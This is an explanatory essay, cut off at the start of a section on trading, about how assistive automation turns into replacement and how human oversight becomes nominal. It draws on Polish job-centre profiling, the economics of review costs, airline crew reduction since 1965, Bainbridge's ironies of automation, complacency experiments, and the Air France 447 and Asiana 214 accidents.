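# How tools introduced to assist people come to replace them, and what becomes of human oversight

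## What complementing, replacing and overseeing mean

Automation moves work from people to machines, often in stages. An employer introduces a system to help skilled staff. If it performs well, it takes over more of the task, and the remaining staff supervise it. This has happened to some extent in airline cockpits, financial trading, content moderation (checking posts on online platforms) and AI companies. The effect of the supervision varies widely, and a person can keep approving a machine's decisions long after the approvals have stopped affecting anything.

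Public job centres in Poland came close to that point between 2014 and 2019. A caseworker interviewed each unemployed person and typed in the answers, and a program turned them into a score and recommended one of three profiles, which determined the help that person could apply for. The caseworker made the final choice but had to justify any change to the recommendation, and HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, describes rules that made a profile difficult to change. Caseworkers changed fewer than 4% of profiles. The program is unlikely to have been right that often, because officials had tuned its formula to put about 60% of people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the others, without any statistical study of what the unemployed needed. Some caseworkers adjusted the answers they typed in to get the result they wanted, so their judgment still had some effect,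 but hardly any of it came through the approval step.

Human oversight means that people monitor an automated system and have the power to correct, stop or overrule it. Oversight is substantive when the person has the time, knowledge, authority and motive to change the outcome, and does so when needed. It is nominal when the person is formally in charge but changes almost nothing. Nominal oversight is still common enough to worry regulators. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, talked with more than 30 employers about automated hiring between March 2025 and January 2026. Its report *Recruitment rewired* (2026) concludes that many employers who automate recruitment probably make some decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the report can't reliably estimate how many employers do this.

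### Complement and substitute

Sellers and managers often say a new system will make staff more effective without eliminating their jobs (complement framing). In economists' narrower sense, machine work complements human work if demand for the human work rises when the machine work gets cheaper, and substitutes for it if that demand falls. By this definition, a tool that doubles a worker's output can still be a substitute.

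Suppose a translation takes ten hours and a tool cuts that to five. Translators as a group will work more hours only if customers order more than twice as many translations. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) says this requires both that customers respond strongly to a lower price and that the human part of the work is hard to replace. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) describes such a case in a model of developing economies. When the price of AI falls by 1%, formal-sector firms expand so much that they employ more people, even though cheaper AI also means they need less labour for the same output.

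According to *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises wages and the demand for labour when ρ < 1 − α, and lowers both when ρ is above that threshold. ρ measures how easily AI can substitute for a worker (at ρ = 1 it does so perfectly), and α is the weight of ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, in production. If α is one third, a common textbook value, the threshold is ρ = 2/3, so AI can be a fairly good substitute for workers and still raise demand for them.

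The same tool can go from complementing workers to replacing them as it improves. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, model freelancers who compete to sell the same service. Let *a* be the share of the job's tasks that AI can complete, and *c* the cost of doing the job without AI. Using AI lowers a freelancer's cost to (1 − *a*)*c*. But as *a* grows, some clients can do without freelancers, so the potential market, S(*a*), shrinks. Each freelancer's sales are proportional to S(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*. They rise as long as further improvement in AI reduces the cost by more than it shrinks the market, and they peak where S′(*a*) + *c* = 0, which Qiao and colleagues call the inflection point. If, to invent some numbers, *c* = 40 and S(*a*) = 100 − 50*a*², the expression for sales equals 60 when AI can do none of the tasks, 68 when it can do 40% of them, and 50 when it can do all of them.

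To test the idea, Qiao and colleagues compared freelancers on one online platform before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The comparison group was construction designers, whose work ChatGPT hardly affected. Relative to that group, translators' earnings fell by 29.7% and web developers' rose by 66.5%. A different statistical method gives a fall of about 15% and a rise of about 23%, so the direction is more certain than the size. The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 allowed a second test. In information security, the number of jobs per freelancer rose by about 11% after the first release and fell by about 6% after the second. The fall is only weakly statistically significant, and these freelancers still had more work than before ChatGPT. Still, a gain followed by a partial loss matches the model's prediction, and none of the 13 markets went from loss to gain.

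Those data end in October 2023, and the tools are long out of date. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) compares demand across 63 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. It suggests that clients may be buying less of what they can easily do themselves with ChatGPT, while freelancers keep a larger role in specialised production such as video editing and animation. If so, the boundary between complementing and replacing has moved, and it may move again. A manager who promises in good faith that a tool will only assist staff may therefore be right about the current version but wrong about a later one.

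### From suggestion to no check

Inside an organisation, substitution changes who has to act before a decision takes effect. At first the machine suggests and a person approves each case (human in the loop). Later the machine decides by default, and a person watches and can step in (human on the loop). Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the approving person to a gate and the watching person to a switch. On a classic scale of automation levels, the computer acts at level 5 if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the move from approval to veto is a change in kind. If the reviewer is absent, an approval rule stops every decision, while a veto rule lets every decision through.

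At the next stage people see only exceptions, which a rule or the machine's own confidence score picks out. This saves a lot of labour, but a mistake that the machine makes with high confidence never reaches a reviewer. At the stage after that, people check only a sample. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes an imaginary insurer that goes from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 when it brings in AI, without expanding its review team to match. The insurer checks 10% of decisions, then 5%. At 5%, no one reviews 4,750 decisions a week. A sample can reveal a problem with the machine, which the insurer can then fix, but it doesn't help the customers whose cases fell outside the sample.

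At the last stage, nobody checks individual decisions. People may still set limits in advance. An engineer, for example, may adjust the sensitivity of a car's emergency brake, knowing that no human could intervene when it activates. Baum and Laux use the same car to show that one person can hold several positions at once. The driver might have to confirm each lane change, be free to override the route, and have no say in an emergency stop. Organisations also skip stages and sometimes return to earlier ones.

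An earlier stage does not always protect people better, either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Each decision still needs a signature, even if the person signing gives it little thought. An attentive auditor who reads one case in twenty may well prevent more harm than a tired clerk who approves all twenty.

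### What makes oversight substantive

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and ask what an overseer needs in order to achieve it. They arrive at four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button, or an objection that the organisation ignores by default, is only a "pseudo-option".
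- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the system, the risk and the possible interventions to see when to act and how.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job too dull to hold anyone's attention.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk. A recruiter who must invite only the best-ranked candidates and also watch for unfair rankings has a conflict here.

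In everyday terms, the overseer needs authority, knowledge, time to pay attention, and a motive. Sterz and colleagues add that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If they are right, an employer who gives reviewers four seconds per case cannot fairly blame them for what they miss. Legislators have made related demands, notably in the EU's AI Act.

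In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) turn these conditions into questions an organisation can ask itself. Does the right information reach the overseers, can they spot the relevant signs in it, and do they interpret those signs correctly? Are they able and permitted to act, and is there an action that would work in the time left? They add that different people can correct single outputs, notice a slow decline across thousands of them, and enforce legal duties, and that noticing the decline may be a job for developers. The obstacles they list include productivity targets that reward staff for accepting the machine's output quickly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) addresses motivation through job design, arguing that people who find the role meaningful and satisfying are more likely to want to do it well.

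Even a well-placed overseer is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other available evidence. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical pieces of student work with a deliberately wrong mark, and told some that a person had given the mark and others that an AI had. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports that the experts, who could see the student's work throughout, were significantly more likely to let an unfairly harsh mark stand when they believed it came from an AI.

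Automation complacency means checking a machine less because it is usually right, so the reviewer never looks at the contrary evidence. Psychologists have also produced it in laboratory experiments. The habit sets in if nothing goes wrong for a while. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational for people to turn to other tasks when a system works reliably, so complacency is not just laziness.

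*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several well-known countermeasures, including having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's answer, auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed with it, and asking them for a reason whether they agree or disagree. The Polish job centres asked for a reason only when someone disagreed.

### What a review is worth

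Oversight costs money, and whether it is worth the cost depends partly on how often the machine errs. In an invented firm, reviewing a case costs $1, an error that slips through costs $200, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors. The value of reviewing one case is the machine's error rate, times the share of errors the reviewer catches, times the cost of an error. If the machine errs in 10% of cases, a review is worth 0.10 × 0.80 × $200 = $16, far more than it costs. At an error rate of 1%, it is worth $1.60, which is still more than it costs. At 0.5%, it is worth $0.80, and the firm appears to lose 20 cents on every case it reviews.

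If one error in 1,000 costs $1 million, the average error costs about $1,200, and one review is worth about $4.80 when the error rate is 0.5%. The table gives the value of one review, which costs $1.

| Machine error rate | Every error costs $200; reviewer catches 80% | Every error costs $200; reviewer catches 40% | One error in 1,000 costs $1 million; reviewer catches 80% | One error in 1,000 costs $1 million; reviewer catches 40% |
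|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $16.00 | $8.00 | about $96 | about $48 |
| 1% | $1.60 | $0.80 | about $9.60 | about $4.80 |
| 0.5% | $0.80 | $0.40 | about $4.80 | about $2.40 |
| 0.1% | $0.16 | $0.08 | about $0.96 | about $0.48 |

But the firm may have no way of knowing about the million-dollar errors. At an error rate of 0.5%, the machine makes one such error in every 200,000 cases. A firm that handles 1,000 cases a week would wait almost four years for one on average. Since its reviewers catch 80% of them, it would wait about 19 years for one to get through. In the records, the errors they catch look like ordinary corrections unless somebody works out what each would have cost. A manager who relies on the firm's own experience will therefore use the $200 figure and conclude in good faith that review is a waste.

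Growing trust in the machine also leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the machine still errs in 1% of cases, but the reviewers have relaxed and now catch only 40% of errors. At $200 per error caught, review is worth $0.80 per case, the same as with attentive reviewers and a machine that errs half as often. The override rate, the share of machine decisions that reviewers change, is also the same in both situations, at 4 in 1,000. The firm might reasonably cut the review if the machine has improved (leaving aside rare disasters), but if attention has slipped, it should repair the review, which would bring its value back up to $1.60. The manager cannot tell which has happened without some measure of the errors that reviewers miss, for instance by planting known mistakes among the real cases (seeded errors).

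Cost also puts pressure on human review. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating a task is falling much faster than the cost of verifying the result, because verification depends on scarce experts and on feedback that can be slow to arrive. Suppose the machine's cost per case falls from $5 to 5 cents while review stays at $1. Review then rises from a sixth of the total cost to 95% of it, which makes it the obvious thing to cut even though it is as valuable as before. A firm is more tempted to cut it if somebody else bears most of the million-dollar loss, because the firm's own calculation then stays close to the $200 version. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models owners who choose how much verification to buy. They do not always buy too little, but where firms share a common risk, society is better off if they move a little of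 their spending from AI capacity to verification.

Sometimes, though, removing review is the right choice. In the last row of the table, review costs more than it saves, even with attentive reviewers and the occasional million-dollar error. The table also overstates the value of review, because it assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If the machine errs in 1% of cases, and reviewers wrongly reverse 1% of its correct decisions at $200 each, they cause about $1.98 in losses per case and prevent $1.60.

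*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people classified statements as true or false while seeing an AI's probability estimate. When the AI was confident, people did worse than if they had just followed it, almost entirely because they trusted their own information too much. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people. With GPT-4o, a leading model of mid-2024, this was more accurate than full automation. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best policy would still send some cases to people, but the gain over full automation would be negligible. The task required no training, and the accuracy measure counted every mistake equally. Where one mistake in a thousand is ruinous, a negligible gain in accuracy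 could still justify having people review some cases.

When automation removes people from the work, it also takes away the practice they need to handle the machine's failures, as Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation in which staff and an automated checker both look for errors. With the best checker, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, against 86.8% with the weakest. But with the best checker it also stops paying for routine practice, and on the day the checker first fails, its staff catch only 21.5% of errors, against 75.0% with the weakest checker. These figures come from a numerical illustration, not a real workplace. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because that is the cheapest plan on average. Keeping enough skill to catch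 at least half of all errors during any breakdown would cost them about 15% more.

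## Airline crews shrink and pilots become monitors, 1965 to 2014

Airline pilots met this problem decades before most other workers. A large jet of the early 1960s carried a captain, a copilot and a flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel, electrical power and cabin pressure from a separate panel behind the pilots. Over the next 25 years, manufacturers automated or simplified most of the engineer's work and moved the rest to the pilots. They also automated much of the pilots' own work, so the two people left in the cockpit spent more of each flight monitoring the automation. No one has found evidence in the accident records that removing the engineer did any harm. Pilots have lost some of their skills through supervising, though flying became far safer over the same period.

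### The fight over the third seat

Until 1965, US rules required a flight engineer on any transport aircraft of more than 80,000 pounds. In April of that year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced this weight limit with a workload test. A manufacturer could propose a crew of two if it showed that two people could handle the work. Douglas did this with the DC-9, whose designers put all the flight controls within reach of either pilot and simplified other systems. Boeing's 737 followed in 1967.

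The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, wanted a third person in the cockpit of the 737. In *Aviation's Safeguard*, an article for the union's magazine, Freeze writes that Boeing required three people on the first 737s, partly because of ALPA's policy. But McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, record that the FAA certified the aircraft for two. Airlines added the third person under labour agreements. In 1970 federal arbitrators gave United's pilots a three-person crew for the length of their next contract, reasoning that two people should eventually be enough but that a third would add safety while the aircraft was new. Western, Wien and Frontier then accepted three as well. Aloha got permission for two in 1971 because it flew in fair weather and light traffic.

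Over the following decade the airlines eliminated most of these third seats. Frontier's pilots agreed to give up theirs in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike over the issue in 1977 and accepted two-person crews in 1979. United, which had received its first 737 in February 1968, flew the type with three people until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. So for 13 years, the number of people in a 737 cockpit depended on the airline's union contract as well as on the aircraft.

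The dispute became critical in August 1980, when the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a larger DC-9, for a crew of two. Boeing was planning two-person cockpits for its 757 and 767, but Eastern Air Lines, the first customer for the 757, had agreed under union pressure to keep a third crew member. In March 1981 President Reagan gave three experts 120 days to decide whether two-person crews were safe. They were John McLucas, a former head of the FAA; Fred Drinkwater, head of aircraft operations at a NASA research centre; and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general and former test pilot.

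Most advocates of a third crew member argued that the extra person added a margin of safety when several things went wrong together, not that two-person crews were unsafe. The third person could look for other aircraft, notice a missed step, deal with the cabin and the radio, and help if a pilot collapsed. The advocates also thought that automatic systems broke down more often than the manufacturers admitted and sometimes made more work than they saved. ALPA conceded that the third person might one day be unnecessary.

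The manufacturers and airlines answered that a third person with too little to do gets bored and distracts the others. They said that two people coordinate better, and that airlines should deal with interruptions by keeping them out of the cockpit. They also argued that sudden illness was a reason to have a smaller crew. If a flight engineer collapsed, a pilot might have to leave the controls to work the engineer's panel, whereas a pilot in a two-person cockpit could reach everything alone. Boeing presented automation of routine control as a help to pilots, giving them more time for lookout, instruments and decisions, but the same design replaced the flight engineer.

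Both sides had money at stake, but McLucas and colleagues thought that money alone didn't explain either side's position. They also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

### What ten years of accidents could settle

The panel collected data on 230 accidents that occurred on scheduled US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. It classed 74 as crew-related, meaning investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

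| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The smaller crews' advantage in the first row mostly reflects the Boeing 747, which flew with a crew of three. The official definition of an accident includes any flight on which someone is seriously injured, and turbulence had hurt many people on 747s. This was the only statistically significant difference, and it disappeared when the panel calculated rates per flight hour instead of per departure.

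The result reverses in the last row, where two-person crews had about 65% more crew-related accidents per hour. It reverses because their flights were shorter. The rates imply that the average flight lasted about 56 minutes with two crew members and about an hour and 49 minutes with three. Most accidents happen near airports, and a flight has one takeoff and one landing however long it lasts, so the panel considered departures the better measure. That is reasonable, but the comparison still isn't fair, because the two-crew group consisted of small jets and the three-crew group ranged from the old 707 to the 747. The 737 was the natural test, since airlines flew it with both crew sizes, and the panel found no significant difference there.

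There were also too few accidents to detect a modest benefit from a third crew member. The rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three. A count of 23 could easily be a third higher or lower by chance, so even if a third person would have prevented one in five of those accidents, the effect would probably not show in these figures. The panel reread the files on all 74 accidents but learned little, because investigators had described what happened and had never considered crew size as a cause.

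The better evidence for a third crew member came from flights that ended safely. Pilots and controllers could report hazards to a voluntary system run by NASA. The panel examined reports of near collisions in which a three-person crew had seen the other aircraft in time to evade it. The third person had seen it first in 37% of these reports. Three people looking equally hard would each be first about a third of the time, so the third person did well given their poor view out. The figure doesn't show how often the pilots would have seen the aircraft a moment later anyway. Two-person crews also seemed to report more departures from their assigned altitude and more trouble with distractions.

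McLucas and colleagues gave these reports little weight. Nobody had verified them, and the forms did not record crew size, so the panel had to guess it from the narratives. The differences also did not appear in accidents or rule violations. The panel excluded collisions that no crew could have avoided and found that two-crew jets had 0.220 mid-air collisions per million departures between 1967 and 1979, compared with 0.207 for three-crew jets. These rates are based on three and five collisions, respectively. The panel left out one further DC-9 collision, which happened despite a fully qualified captain in the spare seat, because it fitted neither group.

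Some of the panel's reasoning was weaker. It cited a study of approach and landing accidents in which the third person had warned of a deviation in only 2 of 12 cases, but that study left out the approaches on which a warning prevented an accident.

The panel found that two-person and three-person crews had statistically indistinguishable safety records, and inferred that two-person crews were at least as safe. The data better support the claim that they were about as safe. Still, two-crew jets had made more than 19 million departures over 14 years, so if the third person had been making a large difference, it would probably have shown. Keeping that person meant paying a third salary on every flight for a benefit nobody could detect. The panel also wanted other protections, including electronic collision warnings, better training in how crews work together, and relief pilots on very long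 flights.

ALPA eventually accepted two-pilot crews. The 757 entered service with two pilots, as did the 747-400, a new version of the 747, in 1989. The panel had also agreed with the union that automation would probably change the pilot's role significantly over the next 20 years. The FAA's tests were poorly suited to measuring that change because they counted visible actions, such as moving a switch, and could not measure the mental effort of a pilot who supervises a computer and performs few such actions.

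### Bainbridge's ironies

Two years later, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why such a job might be harder than it looks. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from cockpits. She used "irony" to mean a result that is the direct opposite of what one would expect.

She argues that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the job make mistakes of their own, which cause trouble in operation. Designers can also automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator keeps an arbitrary collection of leftover tasks. The two main ones are to watch the automatic system, and to take over or call for help when it goes wrong.

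Taking over from an automatic system requires skill, and physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a novice and be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from clumsy control. People usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

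Knowledge fades as well. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills.

The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

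Monitoring is no easier. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but somebody has to notice if the alarms fail. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

The hardest problem is that the company installed the computer because it decides better or faster than a person, and then asks a person to check its decisions. The person can't follow the calculation in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. It is unclear why human judgment should be good enough to approve a decision it wasn't good enough to make. Bainbridge called this monitoring an impossible task. Anyone who approves the output of a system chosen because it outperforms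 them faces the same problem.

Bainbridge's remedies depended on how fast things can go wrong. A plant that can stop cheaply should stop automatically. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its crew must practise their responses thoroughly enough to give themselves time to think. For failures that unfold within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if engineers can't make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. Machines should also fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Operators should control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise in simulators. Bainbridge observed that the most successful systems may need the largest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice on the job.

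The paper is short and mostly an argument, supported by other people's studies. It explains how a person can become a poor backup, but it doesn't estimate how often a backup is needed or whether automation causes more accidents than it prevents. An autopilot could make pilots worse backups, as she described, and still save lives overall.

### Complacency in the laboratory

Ten years after Bainbridge's paper, psychologists had measured people's failure to monitor automation. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults three tasks on one computer screen. The volunteers kept a target centred with a joystick and manually managed the fuel in a set of tanks. Their third task was to catch any fault missed by an automatic routine that monitored four gauges and corrected faults.

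Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some volunteers the routine caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others the number alternated between 14 and 9. Both groups did about equally well in the first block. In all 11 later blocks, people with the varying routine caught significantly more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate in the constant group stayed low.

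The quality of the constant routine made no significant difference. People stopped checking one that missed 7 of every 16 faults about as readily as one that missed 2. Steadiness seems to have lulled them more than quality did. When the experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people and found the gap after about 20 minutes. When people had nothing to do but watch the gauges, detection was very good, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. So in these half-hour sessions people were able to monitor well, but failed when other work competed for their attention. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise concludes that complacency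 occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one.

That makes the word "complacency" a little unfair. People in the 1992 experiment were told to concentrate on the two manual tasks and also to supervise a routine that was not completely reliable, so those who looked away from the gauges were partly following instructions. A real autopilot misses things far less often than 2 times in 16, so its rare failures may be even harder to catch. Bainbridge had already warned against one remedy the results might suggest, making automation fail more often, because artificial failures would teach operators to distrust the system.

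### Which skills pilots keep

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether experienced pilots lose their skills. They put 16 working 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, into a full simulator and removed the automation piece by piece. A colleague in the other seat carried out orders but offered no advice.

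The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. Without the autopilot or the display that shows how to steer, they rarely strayed from their course, although only 2 of the 16 said they practised flying that way at least sometimes. While descending towards the airport, they missed 15% of speed targets by hand and 8% with full automation, a difference that could be due to chance.

The worst result came when only part of the flying was automated. In a missed approach, a busy manoeuvre in which the pilot abandons a landing and climbs away, pilots strayed from the target speed in 12 of 32 cases when they steered by hand while the autothrottle controlled engine power. They strayed in only 2 of 32 when they also controlled the power by hand. Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots did not fully understand how the autothrottle behaves once the autopilot is off.

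Pilots had more trouble knowing where the aircraft was and what to do next. Modern airliners carry a flight management computer, which holds the whole route and moves from one step to the next on its own. The experimenters made the pilots navigate by radio beacons instead, an older method that all of them had learned but none still practised. All but one of the 16 pilots could tune a beacon and fly to it, but 7 misjudged when to abandon the landing, 3 descended below the minimum altitude and 6 then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Most still knew how to work the equipment but had lost the habit of keeping track of the flight.

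The experimenters also introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified them.

| Fault | Pilots who remarked on it | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lags | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator is off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
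| All airspeed readings are wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but fewer worked out what it was, and many got into trouble while they were still puzzled. A stall warning means the wings are close to losing lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose and add power. After the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only 5 added power. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Those who said they practised puzzling failures in their regular training did no better than the rest, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar faults.

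About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds were elsewhere 20% of the time with full automation and 7% of the time when they flew entirely by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more tended to make more navigation errors, and the correlation (0.56) accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues infer that pilots who follow the automation closely keep their mental skills and those who "set and forget" lose them. That is plausible, but testing 16 people on one day can't establish it. Some pilots may be more easily distracted than others, with or without automation.

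The silent colleague and the missing warnings in the experiment made the pilots look worse than they would on a real flight. The experiment also had no comparison group of equally experienced pilots who had spent their careers in older cockpits, so some of these errors may have nothing to do with automation. The contrast between hand control and diagnosis is more convincing, because it appeared in the same pilots on the same day. It also matches a 1971 study, in which pilots who had not flown for four months kept their hand skills but lost much of their skill at the mental work.

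### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. When the readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and two copilots had to fly by hand at night at 35,000 feet while the captain was resting. Without reliable airspeed readings, the aircraft also switched to a control mode that does not prevent stalls. French investigators identified the next cause as "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path", according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

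BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) describes those inputs. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there.

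The copilots noticed the loss of airspeed readings within seconds, as all 16 of Casner's pilots did, so monitoring had preserved their ability to notice a failure. But it had not prepared them to work out the aircraft's condition and respond. They also had to take over as Bainbridge had described, with no warning and no time to build up a picture of the flight. The stall warning made the diagnosis harder because it stopped when the measured speed fell very low and could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and landed safely, so the fault did not make a crash inevitable.

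On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit the seawall short of a runway in San Francisco in clear weather, and three of the 307 people on board died. The automation had not broken down. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, reported in 2014 that the aircraft had been too high on the approach. The pilot flying, an experienced captain who was new to the 777, selected an autopilot mode that made it start to climb. He then switched off the autopilot and pulled the power back to idle, unaware that this stopped the autothrottle from controlling speed.

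A display in front of both pilots showed the speed falling from the target of 137 knots to about 103 over roughly half a minute. The crew noticed at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, too late for the engines to respond. The NTSB blamed the crew's handling and their poor monitoring of airspeed, and also the complexity of the automatic systems and the way Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training explained them. Asiana encouraged its pilots to use full automation, and the NTSB thought that more practice in flying the 777 by hand would probably have helped this crew notice the falling speed. Casner's pilots had done worst in a similar situation, flying by hand while an autothrottle controlled the speed.

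A third pilot in the Asiana cockpit called out several times that the aircraft was descending too fast. On the Air France flight, the captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and could not make sense of the situation either. In both cases, having another pilot in the cockpit did not resolve the confusion about what the automation was doing. Two accidents can't show that a third person never helps, and the Air France captain had not followed the whole flight, as a flight engineer would have.

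### Safer flights and weaker pilots

These accidents are memorable partly because such accidents became so rare. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimate in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* that passengers' risk of death worldwide was one per 350,000 boardings in 1968 to 1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022. The risk fell by about 97% while flight engineers disappeared and computers took over most of the flying.

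Much of the improvement has other causes. Engines became more reliable, airports and air traffic control improved, crews trained to challenge each other's mistakes, and new devices warned pilots of high ground and other aircraft. Many of those devices are themselves automation, but they issue warnings and leave the flying to the pilot. We therefore can't tell from the trend what each change contributed, or whether flying would be safer still if pilots had more practice. But the trend is very hard to reconcile with the idea that automating cockpits did more harm than good.

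Accident rates also leave out the flights that people saved. In April 1984 the right engine of an Eastern DC-9 went into reverse thrust just after takeoff from Atlanta, and the aircraft rolled out of control. Freeze recounts how the crew shut the engine down, climbed slowly at just above stalling speed and landed safely, although no procedure existed for this. The crew had only two members, so the story supports having capable pilots more than it supports having a three-person crew. Nobody knows how often crews save flights in less dramatic ways, so nobody can say how much a further loss of skill would reduce safety.

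Later research is less reassuring about hand control than Casner's. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Both studies can be right, because a pilot may lose precision long before losing control. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as altitude errors of 300 feet, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations from the ideal path.

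Regulators now encourage airlines to let pilots practise flying by hand. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, are warier of training and the other standard remedies in the field that studies people and machines. They argue that training, procedures, design and more automation can all enlarge the problems they are meant to solve. Casner's study gives a small example, since the pilots who had practised puzzling failures handled them no better. The difficulty extends beyond aviation. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a 2012 review of three fields that depend on technology, found that machines had become faster and more reliable but the same ironies remained.

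Manufacturers have begun to question whether airliners need a second pilot. Airbus's chief executive has called a planned cargo version of the A350 a possible candidate for single-pilot flying. ALPA, which once insisted on three-person crews, now calls having two pilots the most important safety feature on an airliner. A European study has since found that flying with one pilot at the controls during cruise can't yet be shown to be as safe as flying with two. The 1981 panel could compare millions of flights with each crew size because airlines had been flying both for years. Passenger airlines have no such record for large jets with one pilot. Removing the second pilot would also remove the person who checks the first pilot's work.

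## Trading moves from people to algorithms, 1987 to 2026

Airlines kept two people in the cockpit who can take over the controls, but stock markets removed people from individual trades almost completely. In 1987 a person handled nearly every trade on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Twenty-five years later, computers decided when and where to send most orders and matched them in a fraction of a second. Trading became cheaper for most investors, but a small mistake could now cost hundreds of millions of dollars while staff were still looking for the cause. People now rarely approve individual trades. Instead, they set limits in advance, test the software, and stop it when it malfunctions.

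### From the specialist's post to the server

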